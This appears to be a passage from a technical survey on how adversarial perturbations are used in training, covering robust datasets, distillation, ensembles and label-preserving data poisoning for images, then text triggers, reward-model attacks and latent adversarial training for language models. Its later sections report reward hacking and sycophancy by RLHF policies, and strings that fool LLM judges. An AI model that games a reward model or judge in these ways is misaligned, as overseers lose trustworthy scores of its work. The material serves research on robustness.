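Adversarially trained networks can help with the first of these requirements, because people find their internal features easier to interpret. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) uses one such network to help people find spurious features in ImageNet. It then identifies the images in each class where a spurious feature is weakest, which can serve as natural counterexamples. The network may well rely on those spurious features itself, but the paper uses it only to help people find them.

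## How else can adversarial directions be used in training?

In adversarial training, a network learns to ignore perturbations that follow its own gradient. Researchers have also used adversarial directions to filter training data, transfer robustness from one network to another, improve accuracy on unperturbed inputs, make the members of an ensemble fail in different ways, and alter a dataset so that networks trained on it perform poorly. Each use assumes something about what the directions encode, so whether it works is evidence about that assumption.

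### Rebuilding images from a robust network's features

If attacks exploit fragile patterns in the data, then removing those patterns should make ordinary training safe. Ilyas and colleagues tried this with their robust dataset. They took an adversarially trained network and wrote $g(x)$ for the activity of its last layer before the class scores. For each training image $x$, they started from another image, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to solve

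$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The rebuilt image $x_r$ gets the label of $x$. Its fragile patterns, which the robust network doesn't use, come from the random starting image. They are therefore unrelated to that label, and learning them doesn't help another network predict it. This works only if the optimisation doesn't change those patterns, which the group assumed but could not enforce.

The method would work perfectly in the case with 1,000 weak features. A robust classifier uses only the strong feature, so each rebuilt example would combine the strong feature of one example with the weak features of another. A classifier trained on these examples with standard training would learn to use only the strong feature and would be 95% accurate with or without an attack.

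On CIFAR-10, standard training on the rebuilt images made networks substantially robust, even when their architecture differed from that of the network that supplied the features. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability is a property of the dataset and is not tied to standard training.

Later tests found much less robustness. Li and colleagues attacked such networks with AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. In one case, robust accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. When the features came from a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, robust accuracy was 3.52% with supervised learning and 0.23% with contrastive learning. They also found that the choice of data augmentation (random changes during training, such as crops and flips) made a large difference, so these figures depend partly on how the networks were trained.

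Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a targeted PGD attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 3/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a standard network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

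The robust dataset clearly helps at 3/255. At 8/255 it is no better than the dataset built from a standard network, and robust accuracy is about 60 points lower than with adversarial training.

Adversarial bugs, which filtering the data does not prevent, seem to explain little of this gap. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset met the group's looser criterion for a bug. Most of the attacks also affected other networks trained in the same way, which suggests that the networks had learned fragile features from the filtered images.

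Crawford and colleagues then used the new network to build a second robust dataset. If that network had learned robust features, the rebuilt images should have resembled their new labels. Instead, they mostly looked like the images they started from, as they do when a standard network supplies the features. The group thinks this happened because robust features are partly made up of useful non-robust ones, as Springer and colleagues had suggested. An image rebuilt to show a dog's nose also contains the nose's fine texture, and a network can learn to rely on the texture alone.

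The visual comparison shows that non-robust features came back, but it doesn't show their source. The optimisation may have added some to the rebuilt images, although Ilyas and colleagues had assumed it would leave those features unchanged. Whatever the source, the data alone didn't force the network to use the robust features.

Filtering can fail even when the data has no non-robust features to remove. In the example from Vardi and colleagues, every training input has one strong coordinate, but standard training still ends at the fragile network. Using a robust dataset therefore relies on two assumptions, that attacks point along features of the data and that standard training will use the remaining features robustly. The results at 8/255 count against the second assumption.

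### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarial distillation still generates adversarial perturbations during training but changes the labels. An already robust network, the teacher, assigns a probability to each class. A second, often smaller network, the student, trains on perturbed images to match those probabilities instead of the usual label, which puts all the probability on one class. The aim is to give the student some of the teacher's robustness.

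Researchers also hoped that this would reduce robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on training images but starts to fall on test images partway through training. But a more robust teacher often doesn't improve the student, or even makes it worse. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traced this to training images that the teacher can classify robustly and the student can't.

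To find such images in CIFAR-10, they trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds. They evaluated each network when its robust accuracy was highest and looked for training images that all 60 got wrong. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small network, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so the images are not simply mislabelled or unreadable.

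The formula for two classes shows why the teacher's confidence on these images matters. Let $z$ be the student's margin on a perturbed image, positive if it favours the correct class, and let $q$ be the teacher's probability for that class. With the usual logistic loss, the student minimises

$$q\,\log(1 + e^{-z}) + (1-q)\log(1 + e^{z})$$

The derivative with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z) - q$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the student's probability for the correct class. Suppose the student can't detect the relevant feature, so $z = 0$ and its probability is 0.5. If the teacher's probability $q$ is 1, the derivative is −0.5, and training keeps pushing the student to raise its margin by any means available. This push disappears if $q$ is also 0.5, because the derivative is then zero.

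Lee and Chung proved that this difference can determine whether distillation works. In their model, each image contains one robust feature and several patches of noise. Most images have a feature the student can learn, but a few have one it can't represent. The student learns the first feature with either teacher. If the teacher is confident about the other images, the student fits them by memorising their noise, and an attacker can use the memorised noise to overpower the robust feature. The error rate under attack is then close to 50% or higher on new images, even those with the feature the student has learned. With an uncertain teacher, this error rate approaches zero.

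The model makes the student blind to the second feature by construction and limits the attacks used in training to the patch that contains the feature. Tests on CIFAR-10 gave a similar pattern. Lee and Chung compared two teachers whose predictions on the difficult images had very different entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. They tested both teachers with five versions of adversarial distillation and reported these averages for the students:

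| Teacher's entropy on difficult images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Fall in robust accuracy from its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| 1.882 | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The two teachers are different networks with different training, so entropy may not explain the whole ten-point gap. Across a wider collection of public models, though, teachers with higher entropy on these images tended to produce more robust students, while teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to produce less robust ones. Lee and Chung therefore suggest choosing a teacher by its entropy on the difficult images, which can be roughly identified with a single adversarially trained reference network.

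Adversarial distillation assumes that the student can represent the features the teacher relies on. When it can't, training it on the teacher's confident predictions can create new adversarial directions that follow noise the student has memorised. These directions don't correspond to features of the task, even though the teacher's own features may be robust and core.

### Perturbed images as extra data

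Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used perturbed images to raise it. Their method, AdvProp, trains on clean and perturbed images together:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Earlier attempts to train on this mixture had reduced accuracy on large datasets. Xie and colleagues blamed batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal activity using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Clean and perturbed images produce different activity, so statistics computed from the mixture fit neither kind well. AdvProp has two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for perturbed ones, and shares all the other weights. After training, it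 discards the set for perturbed images.

The gains were largest outside the ordinary test set. For EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, the results were as follows:

| Test | Standard training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-A (unaltered but difficult photographs), accuracy | 37.7% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures), accuracy | 21.8% | 26.6% |
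| ImageNet-C (corrupted images), error score | 59.4 | 52.9 |

Smaller networks gained less and did better when trained with weaker attacks. The smallest, EfficientNet-B0, reached 77.6% accuracy on ImageNet when the attack could change each pixel value by up to one brightness level, and 77.1% when the limit was four.

The separate statistics mattered most for the ResNets. Adversarial training without them lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. For EfficientNet-B7, the mixture without separate statistics already gave 85.1% on ImageNet, almost as high as with AdvProp. It gave only 40.4% on ImageNet-A, so most of AdvProp's gain there came from separating the statistics.

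AdvProp relies on a weaker assumption than the other methods, because its perturbations can help even if they don't point along spurious features. It normalises clean images separately, so the network can probably still use fragile patterns when they are informative, while the shared weights are also trained on images where those patterns are misleading. The better results on altered textures fit the evidence that adversarial training reduces reliance on texture. But none of these tests deliberately breaks a known spurious correlation, so they don't show that AdvProp removes reliance on spurious features. Xie and colleagues also designed it to improve recognition of unattacked images, not to defend against attacks.

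AdvProp's attacks take a lot of compute. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that accuracy fell sharply, to 66.8%, when the original method was limited to the compute used in standard training, and proposes a version that needs less.

### Ensembles with different weaknesses

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks. It offers little protection against adversarial attacks if all its members learn the same fragile features, because one perturbation can then fool them all. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained the members to rely on different fragile features.

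Their method first extracts the non-robust features that one member, $f_j$, uses to recognise an image $x$. It takes an unrelated image $x_s$ and changes it slightly, until a hidden layer of $f_j$ represents it much like $x$. To a person, the result $x'_j$ still looks like $x_s$. Each other member then trains on $x'_j$ with the label $y_s$ of the visible image, so member $i$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ne i} L\big(f_i(x'_j),\, y_s\big)\Big]$$

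Ilyas and colleagues had built a non-robust dataset in nearly the same way but gave each altered image the label of $x$, which taught a new network the non-robust features. A network trained with the label of the visible image instead learns to ignore those features, though it can still use non-robust features that the other members don't rely on.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with an ensemble of three small ResNets, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another. With an earlier method for making ensembles diverse, 60% to 70% of attacks transferred, and with a second method, more than 80% transferred between two of the three networks. The new ensemble also withstood attacks computed on other networks much better than the earlier ensembles did, with comparable accuracy on unperturbed images.

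The ensemble was still quite easy to fool for an attacker with full access to all its members. We can see why in the model of 1,000 weak features. If three classifiers each average a different third of the weak features, each is about 97% accurate. An attack on one doesn't affect the other two, so a majority vote is still right about 94% of the time. But an $\ell_\infty$ attacker who knows all three can fool them all by shifting every weak feature by 0.2.

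Yang and colleagues also combined their method with adversarial training. The combination had higher clean accuracy and resisted transferred attacks better than adversarial training alone, but it was less robust to large perturbations from an attacker with full access to the model.

DVERGE assumes that the data contain enough fragile features that predict the label for networks to be accurate while using different ones. The low transfer rates support this, since the networks stayed accurate while sharing few weaknesses. The features don't have to be spurious for the method to work. The networks still rely on them, so DVERGE would not help if all the features failed together in a new setting.

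### Poisoning a dataset with correct labels

If perturbations carry features of the target class, they can also do harm during training. Nakkiran showed that this follows directly from the relabelling experiment.

In the fixed-target dataset, each image has the next class's label, such as "frog" for a perturbed dog. A network trained on these images classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly. If every label is moved back by one class, the perturbed dogs are labeled "dog" again. This only renames the classes, so the network makes the same predictions under the new names. It therefore assigns 43.7% of test images to the previous class, such as "dog" for a frog, even though every label in its training set was correct.

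By the same argument, the network's accuracy is 16.2%, because the original network assigned that share of test images to the next class in the list, and renaming the classes makes those answers correct. An attacker who can alter each image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 could thus reduce accuracy from about 95% to about 16%.

This depends on the perturbations carrying features. In the poisoned dog images, both the visible dog and the faint frog pattern go with the label "dog". A network that learns to rely on the pattern will classify real frogs as dogs. Adversarial bugs don't have this effect, because real frogs don't contain them. If the classes are renamed in the same way, Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ perturbations that fool only one network would leave accuracy at 75.9%, so they would be a much weaker poison.

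In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) added adversarial perturbations to every CIFAR-10 training image, left the labels alone and trained new networks on the images. With an untargeted attack and a budget of 8/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise within the same budget reduced it only to 90.52%. They suggested that social media companies could use such perturbations to make users' photographs useless to anyone who collects them to train a network.

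The poisoned network classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbation. When the group perturbed each class towards a specific other class, the network's mistakes on clean images followed the same pattern, so training on dogs perturbed towards "cat" led it to classify real cats as dogs.

Consistent targets mattered even more on ImageNet. An untargeted attack at 8/255 reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while perturbing the images in each class towards a fixed target class reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks push images towards relatively few of the 1,000 classes, so the added patterns don't predict the labels well and the networks ignore them.

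Changing the labels to match the perturbations reversed most of the damage. In a shorter version of the work, *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached 78.98% accuracy when each image had the label that the attacked network gave it. The ResNet-18 may partly have been imitating that network, as Wallace had argued about the relabelling experiment. To test this, the group had the attacked network label photographs of house numbers, and a ResNet-18 trained on those reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Imitation therefore works to some extent without perturbations, but it doesn't explain most of the result.

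Poisoning fails if the network also trains on enough clean data. When 10% of the images were clean, accuracy was 85.34% after training on all the images and 82.30% after training on the clean ones alone. A company would therefore have to alter nearly all the photographs that others can collect.

Adversarial training also uses perturbed images with correct labels, but it has nearly the opposite effect because it recomputes the perturbations against the current network. A poisoner computes them only once, so a dog image always carries the same frog pattern, and the pattern becomes a reliable sign of the label "dog". In adversarial training, if the network starts to treat the frog pattern as a sign of "dog", the next attack removes or reverses the pattern, so it stops being reliable.

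This makes adversarial training a good defence against the poison. Adversarial training on the poisoned images gave 83.01% accuracy, while the best of the other defences tested gave 24.61%. Adversarially trained networks usually reach about 87% on CIFAR-10 even with clean data, so it removed most of the poison's effect.

The argument that adversarial training removes spurious features fits poisoned data unusually well. The added patterns predict the label in the training set but not in clean images, so they are spurious in the poisoned set, even if the same patterns are core features of another class in ordinary photographs. They are also fragile by construction, while the visible shapes are robust. In ordinary datasets, spurious features are not necessarily the fragile ones.

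### Checking what a direction encodes

Someone who is deciding whether to train against an adversarial direction can run several checks first. The experiments above and in the earlier sections suggest how to read the results:

| Check | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the perturbation fool independently trained networks? | The networks share a weakness, which may come from the data. | It is probably a bug, and removing it should not reduce accuracy. |
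| Does it survive small crops, flips and colour changes? | It probably alters a feature that networks share. | It is probably a bug, and sharpness-aware minimisation may be enough to remove it. |
| Can a new network learn the task from perturbed, relabelled images? | The perturbations contain useful features, so training against them may reduce clean accuracy. | Training against them should discard little useful evidence. |
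| Is that new network still accurate when the setting changes? | The features hold up in the new setting, and training against them discards sound evidence. | The features may be spurious, and training against them may help. |

The result of the transfer test depends on which networks are compared. In the DVERGE ensemble, attacks on one member rarely fool another because training has pushed the members towards different features, so a test within that ensemble would wrongly count most of the attacks as bugs. The comparison networks should be trained normally and independently, first with new seeds and then with new architectures. If a perturbation fools networks with new seeds but not those with new architectures, the weakness may come from the architecture, and another architecture might avoid it without adversarial training. Li and colleagues found that attacks that transfer between architectures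 can still fail on networks trained with a different learning method, so a broad test should vary the learning method too.

The test with crops and flips takes the least compute because it needs only the network under attack. Crawford and colleagues note that it works only if the network was trained with the same kinds of changes, and that the result depends heavily on how strong the changes are. It is best to apply the crops and flips to clean images as well, because if the network often changes its answer on those, a perturbation that fails the test may not be a bug.

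Relabelling is slower because it requires training a new network, and it tests a whole set of perturbations instead of a single one. Fixed targets avoid the leak of robust features, but poor accuracy with them is hard to interpret because the visible content of the images may have masked a useful pattern.

Only the last check tests whether the features are spurious. The new images should break the suspected link between feature and label without added blur or noise, because damage to fine detail would make a fragile core feature look spurious. For a medical classifier, photographs taken at another hospital with equally good equipment would be suitable. A network trained in the standard way on the original images should be tested on the same new images. If the network trained on perturbations loses much more accuracy than the standard one, as happened with some perturbations in Sadiku and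 colleagues' experiments on bird and dog photographs, the perturbations probably contain a disproportionate share of spurious features.

Even then, adversarial training may only make the network rely on a different spurious feature that is harder to attack, so the adversarially trained network needs to be tested in the new setting too.

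## Does the argument hold for language models and reward models?

An attack on a photograph can change every pixel value slightly, but a language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words and can't be changed slightly. An attacker who can only write text has to swap or add tokens. Someone with access to the model can also change its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, or its activations, the numbers that its later layers compute. Gradients work for embeddings and activations much as they do for pixels.

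"Imperceptible" also can't be taken literally for text, since a reader can see every changed word. Researchers usually require that the changes preserve the text's meaning instead. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, fooled text classifiers with word substitutions that kept the content, the grammar and the label a person would give. Other attacks add nonsense, which *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes is easy to detect with simple rules. The definition of a non-robust feature still applies, but someone has to decide which edits to permit, and that decision affects which features count as non-robust.

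Gradients can still guide a search over tokens. If a token has embedding $e$ and a possible replacement has embedding $e'$, the swap changes the loss by approximately

$$(e' - e)^\top \nabla_e L$$

The attack computes this estimate for the whole vocabulary and then tests the best candidates. The estimate is less accurate than it is for pixels because $e'$ may be far from $e$.

### Triggers that matched dataset artefacts

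*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng et al., 2019) used this search to find universal triggers, short strings that push a model towards a chosen answer when added to any input. In one of the datasets, SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Adding the word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions.

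Earlier researchers had found that some words in SNLI's second sentences predict the label without the first sentence. To see whether the triggers exploited these artefacts, Wallace and colleagues ranked every word by its pointwise mutual information with each label:

$$\log \frac{P(c \mid w)}{P(c)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the overall probability of label $c$, and $P(c \mid w)$ is its probability when the word $w$ is present. A high value means the word appears with that label more often than by chance. All ten triggers for "contradiction" ranked above the 95th percentile, as did eight of the ten for "neutral" and five of the ten for "entailment". A high-ranking word, "tv", also worked as a trigger when the group added it to entailment pairs, cutting one model's accuracy on them from about 89% to 1.45%.

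This is unusually direct evidence that attacks can find spurious features. The label describes how two sentences relate, so a word that predicts it from one sentence alone can't be a core feature. Some triggers may change the correct label, though. Putting "sad" before "a man is walking" arguably adds a claim that the first sentence doesn't support, which would make "neutral" a reasonable label. The effect of "tv" is hard to explain that way.

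The search found only some of the models' shortcuts. Triggers rarely changed a model's answer to "entailment". On contradiction pairs, the five most effective words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. They pushed one model towards "neutral" and made it answer "entailment" less often. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the models associate entailment with words that the two sentences share, and no fixed trigger can increase that overlap for every pair.

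The rules of the search also affected which features it found. For film reviews, the group banned words that express sentiment, which are core features of the task, because otherwise the attack could add "amazing" to a negative review. Even with the ban, a trigger of three apparently unrelated words lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

Word statistics explained the triggers less well in a reading task, where models answer questions by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. The trigger for "why" questions included "because", the word that best predicted an answer to them. But other words in the trigger never appeared near such answers in the data, and triggers built only from highly predictive words were much less effective.

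### Do triggers transfer between models?

If triggers exploit patterns in the data, they should also work on other models trained on the same data. The SNLI triggers transferred in this way, and a model not used in the search for them lost slightly more accuracy on entailment pairs than the two models that were used.

Later results are mixed. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) found triggers that resembled stray text from web pages and attributed them to unclean training data. On a second model, three-word triggers succeeded 19% to 46% of the time across six tasks, compared with 4% to 21% for random words, although results varied widely between runs. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that triggers designed to elicit unsafe answers transferred inconsistently among 13 open models.

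How researchers choose the trigger may explain part of the difference. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026) studied triggers that make language models less useful. A trigger selected for its effect on many instructions to one model lowered performance by 25.1 points when transferred to other models without adaptation. A trigger generated without that selection lowered it by 16.3 points, and new triggers made for each input lowered it by 14.3. Selecting for an effect across many inputs probably favours general weaknesses over quirks. Nakkiran similarly found image perturbations that transferred and ones that didn't by changing the search.

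### Reward models and the policies that exploit them

Language models also face a kind of attack that has no close counterpart in the image experiments. Developers often train a reward model to score answers as people would, then train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that score well. If people prefer answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ for a prompt $x$, the reward model $r$ learns to make

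$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

as large as possible, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The policy is usually also penalised for drifting away from its starting point $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose one answer in a thousand has a feature that the reward model overrates by 1 point, and all answers are otherwise equally good. The ideal policy gives such answers 0.7% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 96% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty therefore limits the search in roughly the way a perturbation budget does, but the policy can write an entirely new answer instead of making a small edit.

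Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the answers don't improve or get worse. Length and flattery are common examples. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as the exploitation of a feature correlated with reward in the training data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring ones. Length and flattery fit the definition of spurious features well, because they predict approval among the answers people compared but stop predicting quality once a policy optimises for them.

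### Training against overrated answers

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to find overrated answers. It received a high reward for answers that the target model $r_1$ scored above a threshold and that a second reward model $r_2$ scored poorly:

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y)$$

The attack exposed different weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. The attack succeeded in 79% to 100% of the test cases, as judged by humans.

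These weaknesses barely transferred between reward models, but that is likely when the search, like Nakkiran's attack, selects inputs that fool one model and not another. Such a search favours adversarial bugs over features the models share. Missing punctuation, for instance, is unlikely to have been a sign of quality in the training data. Ordinary optimisation against a reward model more often produced good answers with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting.

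The group then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies could train for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse, and the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took about three times as much computation as usual. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

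Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss answers that all the reward models overrate. A shared preference for long answers could cause this, although in a simulated test their policies showed little tendency to write longer answers. Similarly, Crawford and colleagues found that for images, sharpness-aware minimisation removed many bugs but left the shared features as fragile as before.

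Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used a search that needs only one reward model. To find good answers that the model underrates, the search takes likely next tokens from a policy trained to write good answers and favours those that lower the score. It similarly finds bad answers that score too highly, using a policy trained on reversed preferences. After training on these examples, reward models were on average less affected by padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly more affected by capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on another.

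### Does the reliance disappear or move?

A reward model that resists known exploits may still have others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a policy that writes mental-health counselling replies. During training, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and many replies ended with a question offering two options. The reward kept rising, while scores on a separate counselling benchmark improved at first and then fell.

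The group collected about 15,000 pairs that showed the exploited habits, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new reward model again improved and then got worse, mostly through new habits.

This is the clearest evidence that reliance can shift from one feature to another. But the retraining data may have contributed. Each preferred answer had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so biases that nobody had noticed could have carried over.

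Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that change during training. Every five steps, a language model checks the policy's high-scoring answers for new patterns, and a second model then lowers the reward of answers that show them. This raised the average benchmark score late in training from 3.39 to 3.84. The method is closer than a single round of retraining to adversarial training on images, because it keeps updating the defence against the current attack.

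Correcting one known bias can also have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted a penalty for length from the reward while training a small language model. They compared no penalty with the strongest one:

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
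| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues concluded that the policy had switched from longer answers to more confident ones, since a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to favour confident answers. The penalty clearly caused the fall in accuracy, but shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning. The penalty directly targeted one named feature, so the result shows what can happen with that kind of correction but doesn't establish what adversarial training always does.

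They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved, because that depends on the answers the policy writes after training. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared rather than moved.

Two papers report more favourable results. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six likely exploits and trained reward models against them, which improved scores on benchmarks of known biases more than the same amount of general training data did. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trained a reward model to separate the causes of quality from other features. When test answers contained misleading sycophantic phrases, its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on familiar data and 1.1 on new data. Both methods reduced sensitivity to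 the biases they targeted, but these tests can't rule out that a policy would find other biases to exploit.

Language models that judge whether an answer is correct have a similar problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted answers containing only punctuation up to 35% of the time, while specially trained judges almost never accepted any of the ten strings tested. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) later used an automatic search to find other short strings, which fooled six open judges more often than the hand-picked strings did. A judge's resistance to a known list of strings is therefore weak evidence that it will resist strings found by a new search.

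### Training on embeddings and activations

Training on text attacks covers only the edits that the search tries. A perturbation of the embeddings can move in any direction, and the PGD attack used on images works there with little change. Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the model. If $f_\theta$ is the part of the model before the chosen layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest, the objective is

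$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the desired output. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) distinguishes this untargeted version, for failures that nobody has foreseen, from a targeted one that pushes the model towards a particular bad output. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a targeted version that runs 16 PGD steps on the embeddings and three later layers, then trains the model to give the good output anyway.

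*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared training on embedding perturbations with training on text edits. For reward models, an attack could edit a rejected answer up to 512 times and succeeded if the edited answer outscored the preferred one.

| Training of the reward model | Success of simple typing edits | Success of gradient-guided token swaps | Success of plausible word swaps | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
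|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 63.3% |
| Embedding perturbations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 63.3% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 63.2% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 63.4% |
| All of these and typing edits | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 62.9% |

Training against embedding perturbations helped only a little against real text edits. One likely reason is that most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any token, so the model learns to resist many changes that no text could produce. The attacks had a generous limit, and the average number of edits they needed shows more progress. Token-swap attacks needed 94 edits against the standard model, 123 after embedding training and 272 after the combined training.

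Accuracy hardly changed, unlike in most of the image experiments. Embedding training even raised the average score of document-search models from 57.0 to 58.1. But Tamber and colleagues chose the medium training strength to minimise the loss on clean data, whereas image researchers usually fix the perturbation budget in advance and accept any loss of accuracy. Stronger combined training increased the clean loss of a larger reward model. Tamber and colleagues also note that embedding training has often made text-generating models worse at ordinary tasks.

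The combined training also led to better policies. Those trained on the more robust reward models drifted less from their starting point, and an AI judge preferred their answers in about 46% of comparisons, compared with 39% to 43% for policies trained on the standard reward model. The advantage is modest, and the comparison doesn't show which features the policies stopped exploiting.

It is less clear what latent perturbations encode. A deeper layer represents more abstract features than the embeddings do, so a perturbation there might correspond to a meaningful change or, because of superposition, to small changes in many unrelated features. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compared how training on the embeddings and training on the fourth layer changed a model's internal representation of refusal. Because these results concern the trained model's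 features, they don't show whether the perturbations used in training were interpretable.

### Which image results carry over?

In text, as in images, there is evidence that attacks can exploit predictive patterns, and that the search method affects whether an attack finds features that models share or the quirks of one model. The SNLI triggers are a clearer example of attacks exploiting spurious patterns than most image attacks are. The relabelling experiment, the main evidence from Ilyas and colleagues, has no established equivalent for text. Researchers could try one by changing a few words in each review until a classifier gave a randomly chosen label, training a new classifier on the edited reviews with those labels, and testing it on ordinary reviews. The edits would have to exclude words like "amazing", because otherwise the new classifier could learn the task from ordinary core features.

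Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) nevertheless built on the same account in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, training text classifiers to discard non-robust features and keep robust ones. Robust accuracy rose substantially on three datasets, and clean accuracy barely fell. If the training did remove non-robust features, the classifiers hardly needed them on those datasets, perhaps because the remaining words carried the same information.

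The relative-fragility condition's predictions for text still need a direct test. A single inserted word can imitate an SNLI artefact but usually leaves most of the relation between the two sentences intact, so training against insertions should reduce reliance on the artefact. Swapping a few words hardly changes an answer's length, so training a reward model against swaps could preserve or even strengthen its preference for long answers. Researchers could test this by training one reward model against word swaps and another against padded answers, then comparing how long answers become when a policy is optimised against each model.
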